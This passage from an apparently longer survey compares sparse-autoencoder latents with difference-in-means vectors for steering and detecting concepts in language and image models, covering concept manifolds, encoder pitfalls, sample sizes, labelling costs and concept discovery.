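This success depended on using a whole group of latents. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied how autoencoders divide up a manifold, which here means a curve or curved surface on which a concept's activations lie. They distinguish three outcomes:

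- capture, where a small, fixed set of latents rebuilds every point of the manifold
- shattering, where different latents cover different parts, with little overlap
- dilution, where many overlapping latents cover it and no small set is enough

Sparsity helps explain why capture is hard to get. Two shared directions could rebuild every point on a circle, but a penalty on the sum of the latents' values is lower when each frequently used point has its own latent, as in the earlier toy dictionary. In synthetic data with known shapes, Bhalla and colleagues found compact capture mainly when about four latents were active at a time. The shapes shattered with fewer active latents and became diluted with more.

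They then trained five kinds of autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. All five needed many more latents to rebuild a manifold than it had dimensions, which puts them in the dilution regime. For years, some latents responded to the last digit, so they became active every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. For days, different latents dominated around different days.

Bhalla and colleagues argue that this explains several earlier failures of sparse autoencoders, including weak steering with single latents. Steering with a latent for one part of a curve moves activations in a straight line, which soon leaves the curve. The explanation is reasonable for concepts such as years, but Bhalla and colleagues didn't rerun AxBench to test it, and many of AxBench's concepts may not lie on curves.

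Bhalla and colleagues' results also suggest that Engels and colleagues' search could miss many groups, because latents for different parts of a curve can have quite different decoder directions, and cosine similarity won't necessarily group them. In tests on colours, days and temperature, cosine similarity failed to group the latents correctly, while two measures of which latents are active together succeeded. One of these was an Ising model, which estimates how strongly each pair of latents tends to occur together or exclude each other after accounting for the rest. It also found a group that nobody had labelled, for the degree of measurement error in scientific texts. The comparison of measures was small, with only three latents per concept.

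Newer autoencoders replace single directions with groups of directions. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026), which studies image models, reports that these block-sparse featurizers describe activations more compactly, with concepts that typically have two to four dimensions. In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea (2026) found that the groups still divide manifolds into pieces, and proposed a different rule for choosing which groups are active. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) uses labels, in the form of annotated objects, to guide what each group learns.

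### Is there anything between Monday and Tuesday?

If days lie on a continuous circle, steering along it should work better than steering in a straight line. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports more natural changes in output when steering follows a curve fitted through the class means. MAxBench tests this method on days. With all seven days available, it scored 1.93 in Gemma-3-27B, the best result for that model, but in Llama it scored 1.71, below the 1.81 for pairwise mean differences.

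Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, question whether the points between days mean anything. They fitted the same kind of curve in Llama-3.1-8B and moved around it in equal steps. In layer 2, the output barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days. Steering in layer 28, close to the output, gave smoother changes, which could explain why the circle had earlier seemed continuous.

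The gaps between days probably do not represent the time of day. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early" moved a day's activation towards the previous day and "very late" towards the next. Gupta and colleagues reproduced these shifts, but clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Steering halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, whereas steps of the same length along a time-of-day direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours.

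Days may therefore be seven separate states that happen to be arranged in a circle. Gupta and colleagues move an activation from one day to another by subtracting the mean for the first and adding the mean for the second, which is a difference in means between two classes. If days are separate states, latents that respond to single days look less like a failure of the autoencoder. These conclusions may not extend to colour or temperature, which vary continuously in the world.

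## Experiments that combine class means with dictionary features

A trained sparse autoencoder might show what a difference in means consists of, or help remove the parts unrelated to the concept. The difference is a vector with as many dimensions as an activation, so the obvious first step is to pass it through the encoder and see which latents become active.

### Reading a steering vector through the encoder

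Google DeepMind's *[Full Post] Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* describes an early attempt with steering vectors for GPT-2 XL. For anger, the team found a single latent that steered with a better trade-off than the existing vector. They could only partly interpret a vector for weddings. Some of the active latents seemed unrelated to the behaviour, and removing them sometimes improved steering.

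Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, investigated why such readings mislead. Their main example was a steering vector for corrigibility, the willingness to be corrected. They computed it as a difference in means from 340 pairs of prompts at layer 14 of the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, then passed it through a Gemma Scope encoder. A vector of zeros also activated four of the five most active latents, with similar values. Latent 4888, for instance, had a value of 95.04 for the steering vector and 89.06 for the zeros.

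The values come mostly from the offset that the encoder adds for each latent. Ordinary activations have a large negative component along the direction of latent 4888, whatever the text, and a positive offset of about 86 cancels it. Both classes share this component, so it is missing from their difference in means, but the encoder still adds the offset. Making the vector longer doesn't solve the problem. The corrigibility vector contributes about 6 to latent 4888, so a vector ten times as long would contribute about 60, but the negative component would still be missing.

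The other problem is that a latent's value can't be negative. Representing a difference in means often requires negative values, because some latents respond more to the negative texts. Of the latents that were active on either kind of corrigibility prompt, 51.2% were more active on the negative prompts. The encoder gives such latents a value of zero, so they look irrelevant.

They can also make unrelated latents look relevant. Suppose a dictionary without offsets has a latent A for stubborn replies, with the direction (1, 0), and a latent B for weather reports, with the direction (−0.8, 0.6). Each latent uses its direction for both encoding and decoding. The average activation is (1, 0) on corrigible texts and (6, 0) on stubborn ones, so A has a value of 1 on the first and 6 on the second, while B is inactive on both. The difference in means is (1, 0) − (6, 0) = (−5, 0), which means less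 of A. But when this vector goes through the encoder, A's score is −5, which becomes 0, and B's score is −0.8 × −5 = 4. B is then the only active latent, so corrigibility looks as if it consists of weather reports. Decoding gives 4 × (−0.8, 0.6) = (−3.2, 2.4), which is 37 degrees away from the original vector.

Mayne and colleagues found a real case of this. Latent 14004 was strongly active on the negative prompts and not on the positive ones, but its value for the steering vector was zero. Latent 3517 was rarely active on either kind of prompt, but it had a nonzero value for the steering vector because its direction has a cosine similarity of −0.82 with that of latent 14004.

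### Encoding first and subtracting afterwards

Mayne and colleagues suggest encoding the positive and negative activations separately, then subtracting the latents' values. In the example, A's value falls from 6 to 1 and B's stays at zero, so the difference is −5 for A and 0 for B. These differences are correct because the encoder receives only ordinary activations and the subtraction can give negative values. Mayne and colleagues left testing this method to future work and warned that encoding two activations for each pair increases the potential for error from the autoencoder.

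If the aim is a better steering vector, though, this procedure has little to offer by itself. The decoder is linear apart from its offset, and the offset cancels in the subtraction. Writing e = x − x̂ for the part of an activation that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, and a bar for the average over a class, we get

(z̄⁺ − z̄⁻) W_dec = δ − (ē⁺ − ē⁻)

The left side is the difference in means computed on latents and then decoded. The right side is the plain difference in means, δ, minus the difference between the two classes' average reconstruction errors. With a perfect autoencoder, the decoded difference would equal δ. With a good one, the two are nearly equal unless the errors differ systematically between the classes. The decomposition gives a researcher a readable list of what goes into δ, but it doesn't remove any confounds. Getting a substantially different vector requires dropping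 some latents or changing their weights.

### Amplifying the latents that separate the classes

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, reweight the latents of a sparse autoencoder. They score each latent by the absolute difference between its class averages, divided by the sum of its within-class variances. They multiply the values of the k highest-scoring latents by a factor m, leave the others unchanged, decode, and add back the original reconstruction error. Their concept vector is the difference in means of the modified activations.

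Although they describe this as denoising, it doesn't remove anything. Writing dⱼ for the decoder direction of latent j, the new vector is

δ′ = δ + (m − 1) Σ (z̄ⱼ⁺ − z̄ⱼ⁻) dⱼ

with the sum over the k selected latents. For example, if δ = (3, 4), the selected latents contribute (3, 0) and m = 10, then δ′ = (3, 4) + 9 × (3, 0) = (30, 4). The unselected part is still there but has much less influence on the direction.

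Zhao and colleagues ran the plain difference in means on the same labels. The table gives their results for layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B. Success is the share of 50 prompts that produce the desired kind of output with steering, minus the share that do so without it. Relevance is how well the successful outputs stay on topic, rated from 0 to 10.

| Concept | Success, plain | Success, amplified | Relevance, plain | Relevance, amplified |
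|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 18% | 24% | 7.10 | 7.52 |
| Corrigibility | 28% | 30% | 9.27 | 8.86 |
| Preferring immediate rewards | 12% | 18% | 7.83 | 7.62 |
| Amazon reviews | 38% | 44% | 7.10 | 7.35 |
| Political speech | 20% | 36% | 6.05 | 5.44 |
| Twitter sentiment | −2% | 2% | 6.38 | 6.39 |

Success rose for all six concepts, by an average of 6.7 percentage points. But with 50 prompts per concept, each prompt changes the success rate by 2 points, so five of the six gains amount to between one and three prompts. A success rate of 20% measured on 50 prompts has a standard error of nearly 6 points. Only the gain for political speech is clearly larger than this error, and it came with the largest drop in relevance.

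Six gains out of six would be unlikely if amplification had no effect and both methods were equally likely to succeed. But the amplified version has two more settings to tune. For Llama, Zhao and colleagues tried seven values of k and five of m, or 35 combinations. If they chose among these by the scores on the same 50 prompts, that choice alone could explain gains of a few prompts. They also amplified latents outside the top k, using a linear probe instead of the difference in means. This usually reduced success, as expected if those latents are noise, but sometimes made little difference.

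### Keeping only ten latents

*Right Token, Right Time* builds a direction from only 10 latents. The researchers average each latent's activity over the tokens of 200 texts with the target behaviour and, separately, over those of 200 neutral texts. They keep the 10 latents whose averages rise most from the neutral texts to the target texts, add up their decoder directions with equal weight, and scale the sum to length one. They drop all the other latents, including any that are more active on the neutral texts. In Mayne and colleagues' corrigibility data, a rule like this would ignore over half of the active latents.

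Ranking latents by how much their averages differ doesn't protect against confounds either. In the earlier example with baseball texts from American newspapers, the concept contributed 1 to the difference in means and the confound 1.6, so if the dictionary had a clean latent for each, the newspaper latent would rank first. Zhao and colleagues' score might do better because it divides by the variance within classes, and a latent for newspapers would vary among the baseball texts. A person reading the latents' descriptions could also notice the newspaper latent and remove it.

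The researchers used the same direction throughout and varied which tokens they steered, so they didn't compare their direction with a difference in means. The choice of tokens had a large effect on fluency. When they steered Gemma 2 2B away from toxicity at every token, its perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is, rose from 23.0 to 41.2. When they steered about half the tokens, chosen by how far the text had recently drifted from the target, it rose only to 23.9. In separate tests on fear and sadness, steering a moderate share of the tokens in this way achieved 89–92% of the effect of steering all of them. Some of the damage attributed to an impure direction may therefore come from adding it where it isn't needed.

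### Decoding a probe

One can also get a steering vector by training a linear probe on the latents, instead of comparing their averages, and multiplying the probe's weights by the decoder. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (Yap, 2026) does this for a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, about 3 billion of which are active for each token. Yap trained probes for five traits of AI agents, such as autonomy and persistence, on 1,520 pairs of prompts designed to bring out or suppress a trait.

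The test had 50 scenarios in which the model could search the web, run code, handle files or ask the user for help. Steering towards autonomy raised the average number of actions other than asking the user from 0.30 to 2.10 per scenario. The increase was 1.01 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.60 to 1.43), so the vector had an effect. But Yap compared it only with no steering. Yap listed the lack of a comparison with the difference in means as a limitation, although the prompt pairs were enough to compute that difference.

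The vectors didn't separate the five traits well. All of them mainly changed whether the model acted independently or deferred to the user. Two probes on the same autoencoder, for risk-taking and for eagerness to use tools, predicted their labels almost equally well, with R² values of 0.795 and 0.792. The tool-use vector made the model use more tools, but the risk-taking vector only suppressed the model's activity. Decoding turns a probe's weights into a vector that one can add to activations, but those weights were still trained to predict labels.

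Adding the autonomy vector while the model read the prompt had a detectable effect, but adding it only while the model generated its output did not. *Right Token, Right Time* successfully steered generated tokens, so a method's apparent strength can depend on where researchers apply it. Yap's model also has an unusual architecture, in which most layers pass information between tokens through a running memory instead of standard attention.

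### Side effects in image models

Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *SWORDBENCH*, ran the missing comparison between plain and autoencoder versions of the same methods, but on image models. These models summarise a picture in a single vector, so there is no need to choose which tokens to steer. They trained an autoencoder for each of three models and usually gave every method 500 positive and 500 negative examples. They removed a concept by subtracting the activation's component along the concept's direction.

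The experiments measured two side effects of deleting a concept's direction. Collateral damage is the drop in a separate classifier's accuracy when the direction is deleted from pictures that lack the concept. Cross-concept robustness is the share of a concept's AUROC that remains after deleting the direction of whichever other concept reduces it most.

The table shows results for the model DINOv2 on photos of faces, with 39 attributes such as "smiling" and "bald", and on photos of skin lesions, with four concepts. For faces, the separate classifier predicts whether the person is male. Damage is in percentage points, and the ranges are two standard errors across concepts.

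| Method | AUROC, faces | Damage, faces | AUROC, skin | Damage, skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.83 ± 0.03 | 15.3 ± 4.8 | 0.86 ± 0.07 | 9.0 ± 6.7 |
| Same, on latents and decoded | 0.83 ± 0.03 | 16.2 ± 5.0 | 0.83 ± 0.08 | 9.5 ± 10.6 |
| Same, on filtered latents | 0.79 ± 0.04 | 3.7 ± 1.5 | 0.75 ± 0.12 | 2.9 ± 6.5 |
| Logistic regression | 0.88 ± 0.03 | 0.35 ± 0.46 | 0.91 ± 0.09 | 2.3 ± 2.8 |
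| Same, on latents and decoded | 0.84 ± 0.03 | 0.71 ± 0.84 | 0.84 ± 0.11 | 2.9 ± 2.8 |
| Classifier on 16 latents | 0.85 ± 0.03 | 0.42 ± 0.26 | 0.87 ± 0.12 | 0.7 ± 2.0 |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.88 ± 0.03 | 0.02 ± 0.02 | 0.91 ± 0.09 | 1.6 ± 2.3 |

Computing the difference in means on latents and then decoding it left the results almost unchanged, as the formula for reconstruction errors would suggest. All the changes were well within the ranges. Robustness was 0.82 for the plain version and 0.81 for the decoded one.

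The high damage on faces is probably due to confounds. Most bald people in photos are men, so the difference in means for "bald" also points partly towards "male". Deleting this direction from photos of people with hair removes information that the classifier uses. The vectors for different attributes were also very similar. The average cosine similarity between a vector and its closest neighbour was 0.82, compared with 0.30 for logistic regression.

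The filtered version uses only latents that are active often enough in one class and drops those that are active in both. Filtering reduced the damage on faces from 15.3 to 3.7 points, a drop far larger than the noise, but it made detection slightly worse and didn't improve robustness. The support vector machine, a linear classifier that puts the widest possible gap between the classes, did better on all these measures, with a robustness of 0.97. It used the same labels and no autoencoder. So a dictionary can help remove confounds from a difference in means, but on this dataset a standard classifier removed more of them.

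On the skin images, the classifier on 16 latents had the lowest damage of the methods in the table, but with only four concepts, the ranges are too wide to distinguish it from the support vector machine or logistic regression.

Deleting a direction that the classifier ignores does no damage, so low damage doesn't prove that a method has removed the right thing. One autoencoder method weighted each latent by how well that latent alone separated the classes. It did only 0.01 points of damage on faces, but each of its concept vectors was almost identical to the vector for some other attribute.

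### When the pairs are already clean

Zaigrajew and colleagues tested whether a method removes the concept itself by using copies of the same photos with and without a watermark. The watermark lowers a classifier's accuracy, and they measured how much of the lost accuracy returned after deleting the watermark's direction. For the model SigLIP and two combinations of watermark and image class, the plain difference in means restored 89% and 81% of the lost accuracy. Computing the difference on latents and then decoding it restored 76% and 44%. These gaps are larger than the variation between five random seeds. Filtering the latents restored 68% and 51%, but with wide ranges.

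The support vector machine, which had been precise on faces, restored 61% and 31%. A probable reason for these results is that the two copies of each photo differ only in the watermark, so the average difference contains no confound and is close to the change one wants to undo. The autoencoder then has no confound to remove and adds its own errors. On blurred and noisy photos, none of these methods restored much of the lost accuracy.

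The results match the algebra of confounds. If a researcher can write pairs that differ only in the concept, the autoencoder doesn't measurably improve the vector. If the labels come from existing data, filtering latents can reduce side effects, but it needs to be compared with a well-trained linear classifier as well as with the plain difference in means. The readable decomposition can be useful in either case, because it may show what else correlates with the labels. It is still unknown whether the same pattern holds for language models, where a concept is spread over many tokens.

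### Using gradients to steer

Another way to improve on a difference in means is to add information about how the model uses its activations. *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (Drechsel and Herbold, 2026) compared this approach with differences in means and single autoencoder latents on 15 tasks and ten language models, using the same training, validation and test splits.

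Their examples contrast two possible next words in the same context, such as "she" and "he". To compute the difference in means, they fill in each word and record the activations at that word. For the gradient method, they stop before the word and calculate how a small change to the activation would affect the model's loss for "she" and for "he". The average difference between the two gradients is the steering direction.

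A linear example shows why this could work better. Suppose the model's preference for "she" over "he" is β · x + α. The gradient of this preference is β at every activation, so the method recovers the direction that the preference depends on, which labels alone can't determine. In the earlier example with δ = (1, 0) and β = (1, −3), a step of length one along β raises the preference by 3.2, compared with 1 for a step along δ. Real models aren't linear, so their gradients vary with context and the average is only an approximation.

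Drechsel and Herbold scored steering by how much it changed the probability of the target word, and rejected steering strengths that noticeably damaged the model's general predictions. When added to the same activations, averaged activation gradients had about twice the effect of the difference in means. Changing the model's weights along averaged gradients worked better still. The difference in means was the best method for detection.

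These differences were larger than the noise. In a statistical comparison over matching models and tasks, the difference in means ranked first for detection and the gradient methods ranked first for steering. The leading gradient methods were statistically indistinguishable from each other on contrasts between two classes. Much of the advantage of activation gradients depended on choosing a good layer for each task.

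Steering with single autoencoder latents had the weakest effect of all the methods, with an average change in probability of 0.050. The researchers had used labels to choose the latents that best distinguished the concept. Part of the problem was that they chose them using activations from the word itself, whereas steering has to act before the model produces the word. Using the preceding activations instead raised the effect to 0.075, still far below the gradient methods. Choosing latents by their effect on the output, which had helped on AxBench, might raise it further.

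The difference in means has the same problem with position, which is unavoidable in this test. The two contexts are identical before the word appears, so their activations are identical too, and the difference is zero. Part of the gradients' advantage may therefore come from reading the model at the point where steering acts. A difference in means would not have this restriction if it were computed from whole texts that differ from the start.

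Drechsel and Herbold also tried a hybrid that detects concepts with activation values and steers with gradients. It generally improved on versions that used one kind of signal for both, but didn't consistently beat methods based on simple averages. All the steering scores measure only the next word, so they don't show whether a longer answer would stay fluent and on topic when steered with a gradient direction.

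## How many labels are needed, and what can be done without them

The experiments so far used very different numbers of labelled examples. Wu and colleagues gave every method in AxBench 72 texts per class for each concept, while the comparison on images usually used 500 examples per class. The average over a sample differs somewhat from the average over all texts of the same kind, so a difference in means always contains some noise, whose expected size can be found with a short calculation.

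### Sampling error

Let w be the difference in means from n₊ positive and n₋ negative examples, and δ the difference between the true averages. In a single coordinate, the average of n independent values with variance σ² has a variance of σ²/n. Adding this up over all coordinates gives tr(Σ)/n, where the trace tr(Σ) is the sum of the variances on the diagonal of the covariance matrix. The errors in the two class averages are independent, so the expected squared length of the total error is

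E‖w − δ‖² = tr(Σ₊)/n₊ + tr(Σ₋)/n₋

*On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) proves a one-term version for the case where the concept examples are fixed and the comparison examples are sampled at random.

Suppose activations have 2,304 dimensions, as in Gemma-2-2B, with a variance of 1 in each dimension and no correlations. Suppose also that δ has length 10. With n examples per class, the expected squared error is 2 × 2,304/n = 4,608/n. In so many dimensions, nearly all of the error is at right angles to δ. The cosine of the angle between w and δ is therefore about

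10 / √(100 + 4,608/n)

| Examples per class | Typical length of the error | Cosine between w and δ |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 24 | 0.38 |
| 72 | 8 | 0.78 |
| 500 | 3 | 0.96 |

Eight examples per class give a poor direction but an excellent detector. The class averages still lie 3.8 standard deviations apart along w, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.997. The error in direction harms steering much more. Moving an activation 10 units along δ requires a step of length 26 along w, which also moves it 24 units sideways. With 500 examples per class, the sideways movement is only about 3 units.

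Weaker concepts need many more labels. If δ has length 3 instead of 10, 72 examples per class give a cosine of 0.35 and an AUROC of 0.77. Halving the length of δ quadruples the number of examples needed to keep the same cosine.

Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and the sampling error is largest in those directions. The formula for the expected squared error still holds, but the cosine can differ a lot from one sample to the next. Tokens from the same text also resemble each other, so a hundred tokens from one article provide much less information than a hundred from different articles.

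Matched pairs reduce the error because subtracting one activation from the other cancels whatever the two texts share. If every coordinate has variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5 between the two activations in a pair, the variance of their difference is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 1, compared with 2 for unrelated texts. So 36 pairs give as precise an estimate as 72 unmatched examples per class.

### Measured learning curves

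*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) measures how quickly the difference in means settles in Llama-2-7B-Chat as the number of labelled pairs grows. It uses 500 pairs of answers for each of 36 behaviours, where one answer in each pair shows the behaviour and the other doesn't. It computes the difference in means for 25 random samples at each of ten sizes, from 15 to 150 pairs, and compares each vector with the one from all 500 pairs. For most behaviours, the cosine similarity is above 0.9 with 100 pairs and above 0.95 with 150.

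These figures are slightly too high because the reference includes the sampled pairs and has its own sampling error. According to the formula, a cosine of 0.90 with the reference at 100 pairs corresponds to about 0.87 with the true direction.

The behaviours that were easier to steer also needed fewer pairs. This makes sense because agreement between pairs was one of the two predictors of successful steering that Braun and colleagues had found, and the average stabilises with fewer pairs when they point in similar directions. For a behaviour with scattered pairs, more labels would make the vector more stable, but it might still steer badly.

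*To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) varies the number of examples used to compute steering directions for reasoning models that often fail to finish their answers after losing part of their weights to pruning. Directions from 50 examples per class helped about as much as directions from 100 or from the full set. For one model on a set of programming problems, 34.2% of answers finished without steering, and between 52.9% and 57.6% finished with it, depending on the sample size.

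In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), larger samples improved steering even though the raw difference between the classes shrank. The formula predicts both effects. In the example with 2,304 dimensions, the length of w falls from about 26 with 8 examples per class to 10.5 with 500, because averaging more examples removes most of the noise that lengthened it. For a "vegan" persona, vectors from small samples worked best at low strengths, while those from larger samples kept improving at higher strengths. We would expect this if sideways movement limits how far an activation can move before the text deteriorates.

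*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared many steering methods on 50 of AxBench's concepts, using between 6 and 144 labelled texts per concept. In the chat version of Gemma-2-9B, the difference in means kept a relatively large share of its full effect with a few examples, whereas LoRA and ReFT-r1 needed more. The table shows how much some of the methods improved AxBench's steering score over the unsteered model with 24 labelled texts per concept. All the vectors act on layer 20.

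| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.785 | 1.062 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.103 | 0.233 |
| Difference in means | 0.027 | 0.209 |
| Linear probe | 0.005 | 0.142 |
| SAE (latent chosen by description) | 0.027 | 0.071 |
| SAE-A (latent chosen with labels) | 0.009 | 0.031 |
| Difference in means, shuffled labels | −0.017 | 0.007 |

In the 9B model, the difference in means nearly matched ReFT-r1, although ReFT-r1 had scored about twice as high at this layer in AxBench with 144 texts. In the 2B model, the difference in means did no better than a latent that needed no labelled texts. Its gain for a given concept also varied between random sets of 24 texts, with an average standard deviation of 0.039, which is more than the average gain. Yang and colleagues chose each method's steering strength using the full data and kept it fixed for the smaller samples. If noisy vectors work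 best at lower strengths, the results understate how well small samples can work.

### Where each method uses labels

A sparse autoencoder learns its directions without concept labels, but using it for a named concept still takes supervision after training. For example, someone who wants to steer towards baseball has to find a latent for baseball.

| Method | To find the direction | To choose among directions |
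|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | Labelled texts | Nothing |
| Linear probe | Labelled texts | Nothing |
| SAE, latent chosen by description | Nothing | A match between the concept and a description |
| SAE, latent chosen by examples | Nothing | Labelled texts |
| SAE, latent chosen by output effect | Nothing | A way to recognise the concept in the output |

Choosing a latent by its description took no effort in AxBench, because each concept came from a latent's description. In ordinary use, a person starts with the concept and has to search tens of thousands of descriptions, some of them wrong. Testing the chosen latent on a few labelled texts is the obvious way to check whether it responds to the concept.

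Arad and colleagues' output score also requires no labelled texts, but it shows only that a latent promotes certain words. A person or a language model must still decide whether those words express the concept. The search for misalignment latents in GPT-4o needed more supervision, including test questions and a grader. Steering also needs feedback, whichever method supplies the direction. AxBench used a language model's ratings of steered answers to choose every steering strength, including those for the latents chosen by description.

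In principle, choosing a latent should take fewer labels than estimating a direction from scratch. Suppose a dictionary has 16,000 latents, one of which is active on exactly the texts that contain the concept, while each of the others is active on a random half of all texts. An unrelated latent then matches all n labels with probability 1/2ⁿ. About 16 unrelated latents are expected to match 10 labels by chance, but only 0.015 are expected to match 20. Twenty labelled texts would therefore almost certainly identify the right latent, whereas a difference in means computed from the same 20 texts, 10 per class, could still be far from the true direction.

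Real dictionaries rarely have such a clean latent, and tests have mostly not found this advantage. Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes gave no benefit on average with 2 to 1,024 training examples. In Yang and colleagues' experiment with 24 texts, choosing a latent by the labels gave worse steering than choosing one by its description. It also made the results less stable. In the 2B model, SAE-A's gains had an average standard deviation of 0.090 between samples, more than twice that of the difference in means. One likely reason is that a new sample can change the choice to a completely different latent, whereas an average only shifts.

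### What the labels and the dictionary cost

Labelled texts are cheap if a language model writes them. Wu and colleagues paid less than $0.00006 per example, or about $0.008 for the 144 examples of one concept. At that rate, texts for 16,000 concepts cost about $130. They generated a set of this size and published a difference in means for each concept. Together these form a labelled dictionary as large as that of a small sparse autoencoder.

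Choosing a steering strength may well take more work than labelling the examples. AxBench's procedure tests 14 steering factors on five requests, which requires 70 rated answers per concept for both latents and differences in means.

Training a sparse autoencoder is a far larger job than computing a difference in means. Bricken and colleagues trained theirs on 8 billion activations, whereas a difference in means in AxBench uses the activations from 144 short texts. But one autoencoder can be used for many concepts, and researchers who use a public collection such as Gemma Scope don't have to train their own. Paulo and colleagues reported a price of $200 per million latents for automatic descriptions, so describing 131,000 latents would cost about $26.

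Which method costs less depends on whether a suitable sparse autoencoder already exists. For a popular open model, using one may cost almost nothing. For a new model, or a layer without a sparse autoencoder, a researcher could label texts for ten concepts for less than ten cents in total. Wu and colleagues point out that adding another concept later doesn't require retraining anything.

### Labels written by a language model

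Generated texts can contain confounds that aren't obvious from reading a few of them. In AxBench, GPT-4o mini wrote the positive training texts, while the negative ones are ordinary answers from the Gemma model that the researchers planned to steer. So each difference in means also includes the average difference between GPT-4o mini's writing and Gemma's. The bag-of-words classifier probably benefited from this difference, since Wu and colleagues say it exploits statistical biases in generated text.

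The positive and negative examples also differ in genre. Wu and colleagues sorted the concepts into text, code and mathematics, and drew the requests for the positive examples from the concept's own genre. All concepts share one pool of negative examples, which is 70% text, 15% code and 15% mathematics. For a code concept, all the positive examples are code, but only 15% of the negative ones are. By the same algebra as in the newspaper example, its difference in means includes 1 − 0.15 = 0.85 of the vector that separates code from everything else.

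AxBench's detection test penalises some of these errors. GPT-4o mini wrote the hard negatives as well as the positive texts, so a detector that responded only to its style would rank both equally high. But the ordinary negatives in the test again come from Gemma, so recognising which model wrote a text helps a detector tell them from the positives.

A simple remedy would be to compare the positive texts for one concept with the positive texts for other concepts of the same genre. These texts all have the same author, so differences in style and genre largely cancel. Yang and colleagues instead had one model, DeepSeek-V3.2, write two answers to each request, one with the concept and one without.

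With this cleaner data, difference in means still steered better than the latents. In a test on the 2B model with all 144 texts, it raised the steering score by 0.219, while latents chosen by description raised it by 0.074. The difference between authors therefore can't explain all of the lead that difference in means had in AxBench.

Even with one author, answers that have to include the concept may differ from the others in unintended ways, for example by being longer.

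The texts may also express the generator's version of a concept instead of the studied model's. Suppose a researcher wants to reduce sycophancy, and the generator writes positive examples full of compliments. If the studied model's sycophancy is mainly agreement with false claims, the difference in means will represent flattery and may have little effect on that agreement. Belrose's theorem wouldn't help, since it covers only readings that predict the labels. Having the studied model write its own examples, as Chen and colleagues did for persona vectors, avoids part of this problem, but the model then writes the two classes under different instructions.

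Language models also write the descriptions of latents, so sparse autoencoders don't avoid generated labels entirely. But a bad description only gives a latent the wrong name, while a bad set of labelled texts changes the direction that difference in means finds. An evaluation with texts from the same generator may not reveal that change. Testing on some texts that people wrote for other purposes would help to reveal both kinds of error.

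### Finding concepts that nobody has named

All these uses begin with a concept someone has chosen. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that such uses are the wrong way to judge sparse autoencoders. They divide tasks by whether the concept is an input or an output. In detection and steering, a person supplies the concept, and sparse autoencoders have mostly done worse than simple baselines. In discovery, the person has a question and the concept is the answer. The answer can be an ordinary idea such as surprise, because a researcher may not know that surprising headlines get more clicks.

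Their main example is hypothesis generation, from an earlier study led by Movva. The input is a collection of texts with an outcome for each, such as news headlines with their levels of reader engagement, or speeches in the US Congress with the speaker's party. The method

- trains a sparse autoencoder on embeddings, which are vectors that each represent a whole text
- selects the latents that best predict the outcome
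- has a language model describe them

Each description becomes a hypothesis, for instance that headlines about a certain topic get more engagement. The baselines included prompting a language model for hypotheses, topic models, short word sequences, and selecting embedding coordinates without an autoencoder. The sparse autoencoder produced more statistically significant hypotheses than these baselines, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

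This method uses each headline's engagement figure as a label, but it doesn't need a label for the concept. One could use the same figures to compute a difference in means between popular and unpopular headlines, but that would combine all the reasons for popularity in a single direction.

The other main example in *Position* is research by Lindsey and colleagues on how a language model produces its answers, using methods closely related to sparse autoencoders. They gave the model the first line of a rhyming couplet, ending in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, latents for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were already active, which suggests that it had planned the rhyme. Lindsey and colleagues confirmed the planning by intervening on the model. When the model added 36 and 59, one latent represented the final digit of the answer, 5, and another represented adding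 roughly 40 and roughly 50. Researchers would have struggled to collect labelled texts for these concepts without first guessing that the model used them.

Researchers have also used latents to find differences between models and to find patterns in training data. One study found that OLMo2-13B handles archaic spellings in historical texts better than OLMo2-7B. Another found that, in human preference data used to train chat models, people often preferred toxic responses.

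### Checking what the dictionary suggests

Peng and colleagues point out that an unreliable latent does less harm in discovery than in detection or steering. Once a latent has suggested a concept, researchers can label the texts for that concept directly and stop using the latent. Suppose a latent for protests misses half of the headlines about protests. It is a poor detector, but it may still lead researchers to ask whether such headlines get more engagement, and they can use the new labels to find out.

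This check is necessary because many latents in a large dictionary can appear related to engagement by chance. If none of 1,000 latents is actually related to engagement, about 50 will still pass a test at the 5% significance level. The new labels should therefore come from headlines that were not used to choose the latents.

The two methods can work together. A sparse autoencoder finds a candidate concept, a person or a language model labels texts for it, and the difference in means gives a direction for detecting or steering it. Wu and colleagues' labelled dictionary already works this way, using descriptions of Gemma Scope latents as its 16,000 concepts.

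### Latents that change or go missing

One objection to using a dictionary for discovery is that two sparse autoencoders trained on the same data can learn different latents. The training objective sometimes has more than one best solution. Suppose activations lie evenly around a circle, and a dictionary has six latents with directions at 0, 60, 120, 180, 240 and 300 degrees. Rotating all six by 30 degrees gives a different dictionary with the same average loss, because the circle looks the same after the rotation. Training starts from random weights, so chance decides which dictionary it produces. Chance can also decide which of several equally rare concepts get a latent when there isn't room for all of them.

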